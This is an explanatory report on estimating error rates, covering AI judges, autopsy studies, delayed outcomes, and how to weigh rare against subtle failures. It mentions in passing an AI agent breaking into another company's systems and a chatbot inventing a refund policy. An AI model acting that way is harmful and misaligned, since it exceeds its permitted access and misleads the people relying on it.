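Researchers often test a reviewer on planted errors, which tend to be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted errors but only 40% of the errors in real answers, and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If the reviewer flags 10% of all answers, the corrected error rate is 5.9% using the 90% figure and 14.3% using the 40% figure. Correcting with the catch rate for planted errors therefore underestimates the real error rate, and the underestimate grows as the real errors get subtler.

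Asking an AI reviewer several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't necessarily help. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this raises accuracy on the kinds of cases where it is already above 50% and lowers it where it is below 50%. If a model has a 90% chance of catching an obvious error, the majority of three independent attempts catches it 97% of the time. If it has a 40% chance of catching a subtle one, the majority catches it only 35% of the time.

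A reviewer can also miss every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the automatic reviewer flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen estimate can't be above zero when there are no flags. A two-phase audit could still produce a rate above zero, because experts would read some of the answers the reviewer passed.

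### When the experts are wrong

All of these methods rely on the experts' verdicts being correct. When experts read many sound answers, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. If the experts in the invented two-phase audit wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers, they would produce about 8 false alarms among the 800 unflagged answers they read. Half of the 16 errors they found there could be false, which would reduce the estimated number of missed errors from 1,800 to about 900. Correcting for errors the experts overlooked would raise the estimate.

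Existing labels can be less accurate than the AI's. Farahat compared the language model's labels with a field that employers had filled in. In 86% of the cases where the model seemed to have wrongly called a job remote, the advert's text showed that the job was remote. A researcher who trusted the employers' field would have counted the employers' mistakes as the model's.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces statistical methods for estimating a rate when no reviewer is fully reliable. These methods rely on assumptions about how reviewers' mistakes are related, which can be wrong if reviewers share blind spots.

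### When the model under review changes

A reviewer's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a company replaces a model that makes errors in 10% of answers with one that makes them in 8%. The new model's errors are subtler, so the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50, while specificity stays at 0.95. The reviewer flags 12.5% of the old model's answers and 8.6% of the new one's. If the company corrects both figures using the old sensitivity, it estimates error rates of 10% and 4.8%, an improvement of 5.2 percentage points when the real one is 2.

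*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports this pattern in AI coding agents. Li had three AI judges assess code from 35 agents on 250 tasks, and used automated tests to determine whether the code worked. The judges were more likely to accept faulty code when it came from more capable agents. In comparisons between successive versions, the judges' raw verdicts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting them with accuracy figures from the older version increased the average error to 19.5 points. The 19.5-point figure is imprecise because the correction failed completely in about a quarter of the resampled datasets Li used to measure uncertainty.

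Correction can also make the wrong model look better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how well Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But the AI judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's.

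| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same accuracy figures for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate figures for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate accuracy figures gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only the tuned method put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead.

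The safest approach is to have experts label a fresh random sample of each version's answers, but this removes much of the saving from using an AI reviewer. When Li simulated comparisons of two versions with 80 labelled tasks, adding the AI judges' verdicts narrowed the intervals by only about 5%.

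## Checking answers against outcomes that arrive later

Later events sometimes show whether an answer was right, so experts don't always have to judge it. For example, a patient's illness becomes obvious, the date in a forecast passes, or a program crashes. *Outcome discordance* is disagreement between an answer and what someone later establishes to be true. Doctors have long used autopsies to study it.

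### How an autopsy comparison works

*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who went to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. Doctors had blamed similar pain the year before on a kidney stone. The emergency doctor made the same diagnosis, gave him painkillers and sent him home. The man died overnight, and an autopsy found a perforated stomach ulcer. His pain had eased and his blood tests were normal, so a reviewer who read only the emergency record might well have accepted the diagnosis.

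In an autopsy study, researchers take the doctors' diagnosis from the patient's records or the autopsy request form. Pathologists establish the cause of death, and reviewers classify any disagreement, usually with a scheme Goldman and colleagues published in 1983. The table gives the version in Ordi, Ismail and colleagues' *Clinico-Pathological Discrepancies in the Diagnosis of Causes of Maternal Death* (2009), a study of women who died during or soon after pregnancy at a hospital in Mozambique.

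| Class | What the doctors missed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The cause of death, when knowing it might have prolonged or saved the patient's life | Bacterial meningitis treated as eclampsia, a cause of seizures in pregnancy |
| II | The cause of death, when knowing it would not have changed survival | Sudden, severe hepatitis treated as blood poisoning |
| III | A lesser condition that needed treatment or could have mattered later | Mild pneumonia in a patient with eclampsia |
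| IV | A lesser condition of possible genetic or epidemiological interest | A parasitic worm infection |
| V | Nothing | The diagnoses agree |
| VI | Unknown | The autopsy gives no clear answer |

Classes I and II are the major errors. To choose between them, reviewers must guess what would have happened with the right treatment, and they often disagree. In the Mozambican study, two reviewers gave different classes to 19 of the 139 women, and eight of those disagreements were between class I and class II.

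The error rate an autopsy study finds also depends on how thorough the examinations are. Pathologists found major errors in 56 of the women (40%), but they could see only 24 of those errors with the naked eye and needed a microscope for the other 32. Without it, they would have reported a rate of 17%. Even in technically adequate autopsies, the main diagnosis remains uncertain in 1% to 5% of cases, according to AHRQ's *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*.

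### What autopsies have found

A 2003 systematic review by Shojania and colleagues combined 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period. The median rate of major errors was 23.5% (range 4.1% to 49.8%), and the median rate of class I errors was 9.0% (range 0% to 20.7%). *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 autopsies in Berlin, cites these figures and found slightly higher rates.

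These rates apply only to patients who had an autopsy, and autopsies became rarer over those decades. American hospitals once autopsied 40% to 50% of patients who died, but by 1994 the figure was below 6%. *Closing the gap* now puts it below 5% at most institutions. If doctors mainly request autopsies for puzzling deaths, a higher share of autopsies will reveal errors as fewer are done. The measured error rate could therefore stay level even while diagnosis improved.

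Shojania and colleagues used the share of deaths that led to an autopsy to measure how selectively doctors had chosen cases for autopsy. After adjusting for this, the country and the type of patient, they estimated that major errors fell by 19.4% per decade and class I errors by 33.4%. The same team's longer AHRQ report gives falls of 28.0% and 26.2%, though its fall in class I errors could be due to chance.

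Their model also predicted that an American hospital around 2000 would have found major errors in about 8% of cases if it had autopsied everyone who died, but in 23% or 24% of the autopsied cases if it had autopsied only 5% of deaths. The choice of which deaths to investigate could therefore triple the measured rate even if the doctors were equally accurate. The predicted rate of class I errors varied less, from about 4% to between 7% and 8%.

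Later studies have had mixed results on whether doctors are still improving. The Berlin study found fewer class I errors in 2008 than in 1988. *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies covering 6,305 autopsies and found no change in class I errors over time. The pooled rates were 6.5% for class I errors and 19.3% for all major errors. Hospitals that autopsied more of their dead tended to find lower rates.

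The denominator of an error rate can be unclear, as it is in a South African study, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*. Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong (2026) found 51 major errors at one hospital, 45 of them in class I. They divided the 51 by all 267 autopsies from 2013 to 2018 and got 19.1%. But they excluded cases with incomplete records, and they mention 154 cases in connection with their inclusion criteria. If they could compare diagnoses in only those 154, the rate was 33%.

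### What unchecked cases could hide

Suppose someone checks a tenth of all cases and finds that 20% of those are wrong. Weighted by their share of all cases, as in a two-phase audit, the checked cases contribute 0.1 × 20% = 2 percentage points to the overall rate. The rest depends on an unknown number:

| Error rate among unchecked cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% (half the rate among checked cases) | 11% |
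| 20% (the same rate) | 20% |
| 100% | 92% |

Without any assumption about the unchecked cases, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. The width of this range always equals the share of cases that nobody checked. A company that checked 100,000 of a million answers would have a range just as wide as one that checked 100 of 1,000, though it would know the 20% more precisely.

The same calculation gives very different ranges for two real studies.

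| | Deaths | Autopsies | Major errors among autopsies | Possible rate among all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* | 2,076 | 289 (14%) | 30% | 4% to 90% |
| Ordi and colleagues, 2009 | 179 | 139 (78%) | 40% | 31% to 54% |

The extremes of the range are unlikely, since nobody believes doctors misdiagnosed every patient who didn't have an autopsy. But choosing a number between them requires evidence about how people selected the cases to check.

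Choosing which cases to check can bias the measured error rate if the people choosing can tell which ones are wrong. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) studied 270 deaths in an intensive care unit, 126 of which led to an autopsy. Doctors were more likely to request an autopsy when they were unsure of the diagnosis. Yet the autopsies revealed fatal but potentially treatable errors in 8.7% of the patients whose diagnosis had seemed completely certain, 10.0% of those with minor doubts and 10.5% of those with major doubts. Since the error rate varied so little with doctors' certainty, favoring uncertain cases shouldn't raise the rate found by autopsy much.

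However, those percentages come from only 12 errors, too few to rule out a large difference between the groups. The patients who had autopsies were also younger and had shorter stays in intensive care, so they differed from the other patients in more than certainty. Podbregar and colleagues' results make it reasonable to assume that unchecked cases are wrong nearly as often as checked ones, but they don't prove it.

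Shojania and colleagues used another kind of evidence, comparing places that check different shares of their cases. In the AHRQ version of their analysis, each 10% increase in the autopsy rate was associated with a 12% relative fall in major errors, so major errors are probably less common among unchecked deaths than among checked ones. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* cites the team's conclusion that autopsy rates of 30% to 40% are enough for a fairly accurate estimate of major errors. That conclusion depends on the evidence about how deaths are selected for checking. If 35% of deaths were checked and 20% of those had errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 72% without assumptions about the unchecked deaths.

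### Choosing cases at random

Checking randomly chosen cases removes the need for such assumptions, because only chance determines which cases get checked. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, people have checked 1,000 that caught their attention, and 200 of those were wrong. From those checks alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. A researcher then checks 200 of the other 9,000 at random and finds 20 errors. The estimated error rate for those 9,000 is 10%, with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 14.9%, so the estimated overall rate is 11%, with an interval of about 8% to 15%.

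A random sample has to be drawn from the whole population of interest. *Clinico-pathological discrepancies in the diagnosis of causes of death in adults* (Ordi, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) describes a study at a hospital whose doctors requested between 5 and 12 autopsies a day. To avoid favouring interesting cases, the researchers took the two patients who had died closest to eight in the morning. They found major errors in 58% of 112 patients. Choosing by time of death made the sample close to random among the requests, but doctors and families had already decided which deaths led to a request.

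Even a hospital that autopsied everyone who died would learn little about patients who survived. The AHRQ report points out that the right denominator for judging doctors is all the patients they treated. Missing ten heart attacks among the dead would be poor if the hospital had correctly diagnosed 20 others, but good if it had diagnosed 2,000. After an extensive search, the AHRQ team found suitable data for only five conditions.

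### Linking an early visit to a later diagnosis

Researchers can also use hospital and insurance records to follow living patients. *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) describes a method of searching for dangerous diagnoses made soon after harmless ones. Its main example is dizziness, which can come from an inner-ear problem or a small stroke. A small stroke is often followed by a larger one within days or weeks.

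Researchers first take people admitted to hospital with a stroke and look back for earlier visits that ended with a harmless diagnosis. Visits for dizziness are unusually common in the two weeks before the stroke admission. Researchers then take everyone whom an emergency department sent home with "benign" dizziness and count how many later have a stroke.

Some of those people would have had a stroke anyway, so what matters is the excess:

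excess strokes = strokes observed − strokes expected without a missed diagnosis

Two checks can help show whether missed diagnoses caused the excess. First, the extra strokes should come soon after the visit, because the risk of a major stroke after a small one is highest in the first 30 days and tapers off by day 90. Second, diseases unrelated to dizziness should not increase. In Liberman and Newman-Toker's example, heart attacks stayed at their normal rate after the visits, so the patients were not just in poor general health.

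Chang, Bery and colleagues applied the method to 144,355 clinic patients in *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of "benign dizziness" is lower in specialty care*. In the first 30 days there were 24.9 excess stroke admissions per 10,000 visits to general doctors and 10.6 per 10,000 visits to specialists. The researchers matched the two groups on underlying stroke risk. Long-term risk did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests the matching worked, but the interval for the relative risk (0.9 to 1.9) does not rule out a real difference.

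Counting every later stroke can overstate how many strokes were missed. Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, followed 77,315 people sent home from California emergency departments after a visit for dizziness. Within 30 days, 94 of them (about one in 830) were hospitalized with a stroke, and 33 of the 94 died or could not go straight home afterwards. But more than half of the strokes were in the front of the brain, and strokes that cause dizziness are mostly at the back. If only the 38 patients with damage at the back had a missed stroke at the first visit, the rate of missed strokes was about one in 2,000.

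The method can also understate errors. If a doctor misses a small stroke and the patient recovers without going back to hospital, there is no later diagnosis to find. SPADE therefore measures the harm from missed diagnoses better than it measures how often doctors miss them. It also can't identify which patients were misdiagnosed. If researchers expect 30 strokes and observe 50, they can estimate that 20 followed from missed diagnoses, but not which 20.

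### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast-screening programmes have a simpler version of this check. If a woman's mammogram seems clear but doctors diagnose breast cancer before her next screening, the programme records an *interval cancer*. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram and others grew afterwards, so a single interval cancer doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. A randomised trial can still compare two ways of reading mammograms by their interval cancer rates, because fast-growing tumours should be equally common in both groups.

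A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women checked AI-supported mammography screening against cancers diagnosed later (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while the usual two radiologists without AI found 73.8%. AI support did not increase false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

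Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial this large can't measure a 12% difference precisely. Suppose 106 women in one group and 93 in the other had an interval cancer, a 12% difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a sixth, so the trial couldn't show either that AI prevents interval cancers or that it makes no difference.

The higher detection rate also needs care, because sensitivity here means cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. If the two groups were the same size, the published percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 interval cancers in the group without AI:

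| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 282 | 363 |
| Interval cancers | 100 | 88 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Screening found 81 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 12 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused symptoms. Early detection can save a life when a tumour is dangerous, but treating a harmless one only harms the patient. Researchers would need longer follow-up to tell how many of the extra cancers were dangerous.

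### Later outcomes for AI answers

Much of what AI systems produce also meets a later test, though each kind of test can mislead.

| AI output | Later outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers undo the change or find a fault | They may undo sound code because plans changed, while faulty code may not fail for years |
| A forecast | The event happens or it doesn't | A forecast of 70% is compatible with either result |
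| A citation | Someone looks up the source | People mostly look up citations that seem odd |
| Triage advice, on how urgently someone needs care | A hospital makes a final diagnosis | People told to stay at home may never see a doctor |

A company could also compare observed with expected outcomes for code. Suppose an AI changes 10,000 passages of code and programmers have to repair 600 of them within 30 days. If 2% of similar, unchanged passages needed repairs over the same period, the company would expect 200 repairs. The excess is 400, so about 4% of the changes seem to have introduced a fault. Repairs in parts of the program that the AI's changes couldn't affect can serve the same purpose as the unrelated disease. If those repairs also rose, the programmers may have been looking harder for faults.

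Researchers have to judge forecasts in groups. If an AI gives each of 100 unrelated events a 90% chance and only 75 happen, it was overconfident, even though no single forecast was clearly wrong. Researchers also have to wait until every question in the group has reached its deadline. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within a year, and the 20 that happen are spread evenly over the year. After six months, only ten questions have a definite answer, all because the event happened. Anyone who scored only those ten would conclude that the AI's probabilities were far too low.

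Citations are the easiest to check because the truth is available as soon as the AI answers. A researcher can draw a random sample and look up each source to see whether it exists and supports the claim.

Triage advice affects whether anyone learns if it was correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have a serious illness. The chatbot sends 40 of them to hospital and tells the other ten to rest at home. Five of those ten get worse and go to hospital anyway, and the other five never go. The hospital's records would show 45 serious illnesses, of which the chatbot caught 40, so its sensitivity would appear to be 89% when it was really 80%. Researchers would have to follow up a random sample of the people told to stay at home to estimate how many cases the records miss.

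### Wrong answers that were reasonable

An outcome can show that an answer was wrong without showing that a better answer was possible. Fröhlich, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Are Autopsy Findings Still Relevant to the Management of Critically Ill Patients*, compared records with autopsy findings for 204 patients who died in a Dublin intensive care unit. Sixteen patients (7.8%) had a major error, five of them class I and 11 class II. In more than half of all cases with a discrepancy, including minor ones, doctors had ordered appropriate tests but could not have made the diagnosis in the time available. If the same was true of the 16 major errors, fewer than 4% of the patients had a major error that their doctors could have avoided.

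The opposite also happens, because a careless answer can turn out to be right. These invented chatbot answers show all four combinations:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable on the information available** | It gives a child's dose after asking for the child's weight | It gives the time of a train that the operator cancels an hour later |
| **Not reasonable** | It guesses a child's dose without asking for the weight, and the dose happens to suit the child | It guesses the dose, and the dose is too high |

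Checking against outcomes flags both answers in the right-hand column but passes the lucky guess. A developer looking for faults to fix should also count the lucky guess, because the same answer could be wrong for a lighter child.

Reviewers can use the missed-opportunity rule to separate reasonable answers from unreasonable ones. Mixing in a random sample of answers that proved right, and hiding every outcome from the reviewers, reduces hindsight bias and reveals lucky guesses.

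### When the truth never arrives

Some answers can never be checked because the outcome stays unknown. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* compared emergency diagnoses with those made at follow-up for 662 patients. It gives an error rate of 18.0%, leaving out patients whose dizziness had no known cause. But 104 patients still had no clear diagnosis after follow-up. If the 18.0% refers to the other 558, about 100 of their emergency diagnoses were wrong, and the rate among all 662 could be from 15% to 31%, depending on how many of the 104 were also misdiagnosed.

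Most chatbot answers, particularly those with subtle errors, probably remain unresolved because no later outcome shows whether they were right. A traveller who is told that a museum is closed may never walk past and see that it is open. Leaving unresolved cases out of the calculation gives an accurate error rate only if they contain errors as often as the resolved ones. Counting them as correct makes the error rate too low. It is better to publish the share of unresolved cases and the range of error rates they allow, and to have second readers judge a random sample of them.

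Other outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Khaba and colleagues published results in 2026 for patients who had died by 2018, and few AI models stay in use for close to eight years. A company can get results sooner by counting only the errors discovered within a fixed time, such as 30 days, as long as it uses the same limit for every model.

Newer models look better than they are unless every model's answers are tracked for the same length of time. Suppose two versions of a coding model both introduce faults in 6% of their changes, and a third of the faults surface in the first month and the rest within a year. If a company has tracked the old version's changes for a year and the new version's for a month, it will have found faults in 6% of the old version's changes and 2% of the new one's. Counting only the faults found within a month of each change would give 2% for both.

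## Deciding how much attention each kind of failure deserves

An accurate error rate doesn't show how much attention an error deserves, because a thousand misspelt names may matter less than one wrong dose. Comparing kinds of failure requires an estimate of the total harm each one does:

expected harm = exposure × rate × average harm per error

Suppose people use an AI system ten million times, and we measure harm in hours of lost time. Once, the system deletes a company's records, and staff spend 10,000 hours restoring them. One answer in 100 contains a subtle error that costs someone three minutes, or 0.05 hours.

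| | Deleted records | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million | 10 million |
| Rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Number of errors | 1 | 100,000 |
| Average harm, in hours | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm, in hours | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The subtle errors are 100,000 times as common but do half as much harm in total. They would do more harm if the average subtle error wasted more than 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. This break-even figure is often easier to use than an exact estimate, since reviewers may be able to tell that an error wastes more than six minutes without knowing how much more.

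The average has to include the few subtle errors that turn out very badly. If one in 10,000 leads to 1,000 lost hours, perhaps because a wrong figure is used in a building's design, those ten errors add 10,000 hours and bring the total to about 15,000. A reviewer who recorded only the typical loss of three minutes would rank the two failures in the wrong order.

The figure for deleted records is also much less certain than it looks, because it rests on one event in ten million uses. At 95% confidence, the true average for that many uses could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the expected harm could be as low as 250 hours or as high as 56,000.

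### Correction, accumulation and shared errors

People catch some errors before they do any harm, which adds another term:

expected harm = exposure × rate × (1 − chance of correction) × average harm if uncorrected

A failure that is easy to notice does less harm if someone has time to act. Suppose the harms in the table occur only when nobody steps in. If staff stop 80% of the deletions in time and users catch 10% of the subtle errors, the expected harm is 2,000 hours for the deletions and 4,500 for the subtle errors.

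*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) applies a similar formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012 a software update reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took to stop the system.

Srivastava and Sah calculate that the update had a 98% chance of failing, but they get this figure by treating the actual loss as the expected loss. A single disaster can't show how often such updates fail. If one in 100 failed, their other figures would give an expected loss of $4.5 million per update.

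The formula also assumes that the harm from each error doesn't depend on the others. Ten small mistakes in one patient's record can do more damage than one in each of ten records, because doctors use one entry to check another. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors in a record, 100,000 errors spread across 100,000 records still cause 5,000 hours of harm, but the same errors in 10,000 records, ten in each, cause 50,000 hours.

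When errors are shared across answers, their total is harder to predict. If a model makes independent errors in 1% of ten million answers, the total will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000. If instead an update has a 1% chance of making every answer wrong, the expected number of errors is the same, but the actual number will be either zero or ten million.

Ten million errors at once may also do more harm per error, since everyone needs help at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, states that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many businesses at once. But a single fix can remove a shared error everywhere.

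### The case for attending to salient failures

One event can prove that a kind of failure is possible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that incident reports can reveal new risks, partly because models may show unexpected abilities only after release. They include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. An investigator who understands how a near miss happened can look for the same weakness in other systems before anyone gets hurt.

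The cases don't have to be representative for this to work. Trout and colleagues give the example of the Closed Claims Project, which studied malpractice claims to develop better practices, even though claims are a skewed sample of medical errors. Trout and colleagues credit those practices with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths.

A rare failure may also become common. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so records of past losses soon go out of date. If some kind of failure became more frequent at the same pace, one case this year would become eight next year and 64 the year after. Nobody knows whether failures grow in step with task length, but the problem could grow while a company waited for a reliable base rate.

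Trout and colleagues also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples run from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the worst case on record tends to get worse as more people use AI, even if each use is no more dangerous than before. Several of the authors also work for insurers, which would benefit from demand for AI insurance.

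Rare catastrophes may deserve attention because they could do more harm than all other AI failures combined. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. Ordinary samples are too small to contain such an event.

How much attention a catastrophe deserves depends heavily on its probability. If the system in the first example is used ten million times a month, its subtle errors cause 60,000 hours of harm a year. A catastrophe that would cause 100 million hours of harm outweighs them if its yearly chance is above about one in 1,700. At one in 100, its expected harm is a million hours a year, and at one in a million, it is 100 hours. Someone who wants to put catastrophes first therefore has to defend an estimate of their probability, which incident counts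 can't provide.

This argument is also about severity rather than salience. A gibberish summary is highly salient but almost harmless, and the worst catastrophe may be one that has received no news coverage because it has never happened.

### The case for attending to quiet ones

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most serious failures are hard to notice. They point out that organisations rarely adopt a system that is obviously broken. A system that seems competent gets used far more, so people are exposed to its errors much more often.

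Kasneci and Kasneci are most concerned about failures that weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. If an AI system usually works well, its users may come to trust it more than its accuracy justifies, a gap they call *calibration debt*. Severe failures may be too rare to make people cautious again. In the example, if users caught half of the subtle errors at first but only a tenth once they trusted the system, the harm would rise by 80%, from 2,500 hours to 4,500, without any change in the model.

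Organisations can lose the ability to correct errors too. A company may keep a human reviewer in name while giving that person too little time, evidence or authority to overrule the AI. Staff may also turn a tentative AI answer into a polished report that omits the doubt, which makes any error harder for the next reader to catch.

Kasneci and Kasneci present this as a perspective and don't estimate how common such failures are. Other evidence supports part of the argument. The hospital staff's voluntary reports mentioned none of eight fatal adverse events, which shows that severe harm can go unreported. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people caught fewer of a model's mistakes when they had its help. But the argument about institutions depends on people getting worse at catching errors over months or years, which neither finding shows.

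How noticeable a failure is should therefore affect its priority only insofar as it changes the chance that someone will correct it. A company shouldn't give a failure extra weight because it made headlines, or assume that an error must be important because nobody has noticed it.

### Do minor errors predict severe ones?

Random review finds many more minor errors than severe ones, so it would be more useful if the minor ones helped predict the severe ones. Herbert Heinrich proposed a similar relationship for industrial accidents in the 1930s. He analyzed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

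The triangle combines the claim that the ratio of minor to severe accidents is stable with the common-cause hypothesis, which is that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. Only the common-cause hypothesis gives a reason to expect that preventing minor accidents will prevent severe ones. At a refinery, for example, falls on the stairs and explosions can have different causes, so preventing the falls might not make an explosion less likely.

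The evidence for a fixed ratio is poor. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio.

Ratios from medicine also differ greatly from Heinrich's. His figures imply one major injury in 330 incidents. The emergency-department estimate that Hunter and colleagues cite implies about one case of serious harm for every 19 errors, and in the English review of family doctors, more than a third of missed opportunities caused moderate or severe harm. These studies define severity differently, which is a reason not to apply a ratio from one field to another.

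The evidence that minor accidents predict severe ones is better. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records of more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. Mines with more lesser incidents were more likely to have a death, and more severe kinds of incident were generally better predictors. But whether the results formed a neat triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore divided injuries by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion, but it uses data from the same federal agency and so adds little independent support.

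A prediction of this kind doesn't prove a common cause. A badly run mine might have loose handrails and poor ventilation, and fixing the handrails wouldn't make the air safer. Research on causes is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes for minor and severe accidents and another that found consistent ones.

Failures can become more frequent while the risk of death falls. Slides from NEXTOR (2019), a group of American universities that study air transport, show that accidents and incidents per 100,000 domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Over the same period, a passenger's risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

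The slides also compare major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Airlines with more incidents had slightly lower death risks (a correlation of −0.10), and the negative correlation was stronger for serious accidents (−0.34). These correlations are too weak to show that incidents make an airline safer. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the correlations don't support using an airline's minor incidents to judge its risk of a fatal crash.

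Whether minor AI errors warn of severe ones probably depends on the kind of error. A chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms can make both harmless and fatal mistakes, so finding the harmless ones gives useful warning of the fatal ones. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the cause may have little in common with what makes a chatbot misquote a newspaper. Researchers can test the link by recording the cause of each severe failure and checking whether the same cause appears among minor errors in a random sample. Until they do, a fall in minor errors is not evidence that severe failures have become less likely.

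### Have salient failures diverted attention?

Skewed news coverage doesn't prove that money or effort has gone to the wrong problems. Proving that would require figures for budgets, rules or research before and after a famous AI failure, and evidence that work on more common errors shrank or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

There is little evidence that salient AI failures have drawn attention from subtler ones. Kasneci and Kasneci write that discussion of AI safety focuses disproportionately on visible failures, but they don't measure it. Srivastava and Sah make a different claim, that companies spend too much on improving models and too little on stopping errors from causing harm, but they give no spending figures.

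Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. This suggests worry affects decisions, but it doesn't show whether famous failures caused the worry or whether the leaders neglected other errors as a result.

The American state laws on incident reporting cover catastrophes but not ordinary wrong answers. This fits the theory that salient failures draw attention from more frequent subtle errors, but legislators could also have chosen that threshold because catastrophes are severe, which is a good reason.

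A salient failure can also lead people to look for subtle ones, as when OpenAI's disclosure apparently prompted Anthropic to search its logs. The psychology of availability gives a reason to suspect that vivid AI failures crowd out work on more common errors, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Did measuring harm in hospitals reduce it?

Money spent on measuring errors is wasted if nobody uses the results to prevent them. Hospitals have had years to act on such measurements, and the early results were discouraging. American hospitals put a lot of effort into safety after the Institute of Medicine estimated deaths from medical error in 1999. Landrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, then measured harm at ten randomly chosen North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007.

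Nurses used the Global Trigger Tool to review about 100 admissions per quarter across the ten hospitals, and two doctors independently evaluated each suspected harm. The hospitals' own reviewers found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or 25.1 per 100. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate fell by about 1% a year, a decline that was not statistically significant.

That result leaves open whether harm fell or rose, because a sample of ten admissions per hospital per quarter was too small to tell. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6% a year to a rise of 4%, so over five years harm could have fallen by as much as 27% or risen by as much as 22%. Reviewers from outside the hospitals found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over five years, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

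Later measurements disagree. The table draws on a federal inspector general's report, Grimm's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022); Advisory Board's summary of it (2022); and two AHRQ pages, *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)* and *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025).

| What reviewers counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients with an adverse event | 2008 to 2018 | 13.5% to 12% |
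| The same, plus patients with only temporary harm | 2008 to 2018 | 27% to 25% |
| Specific adverse events in surgery, heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients | 2010 to 2019 | Down 31% to 39% |
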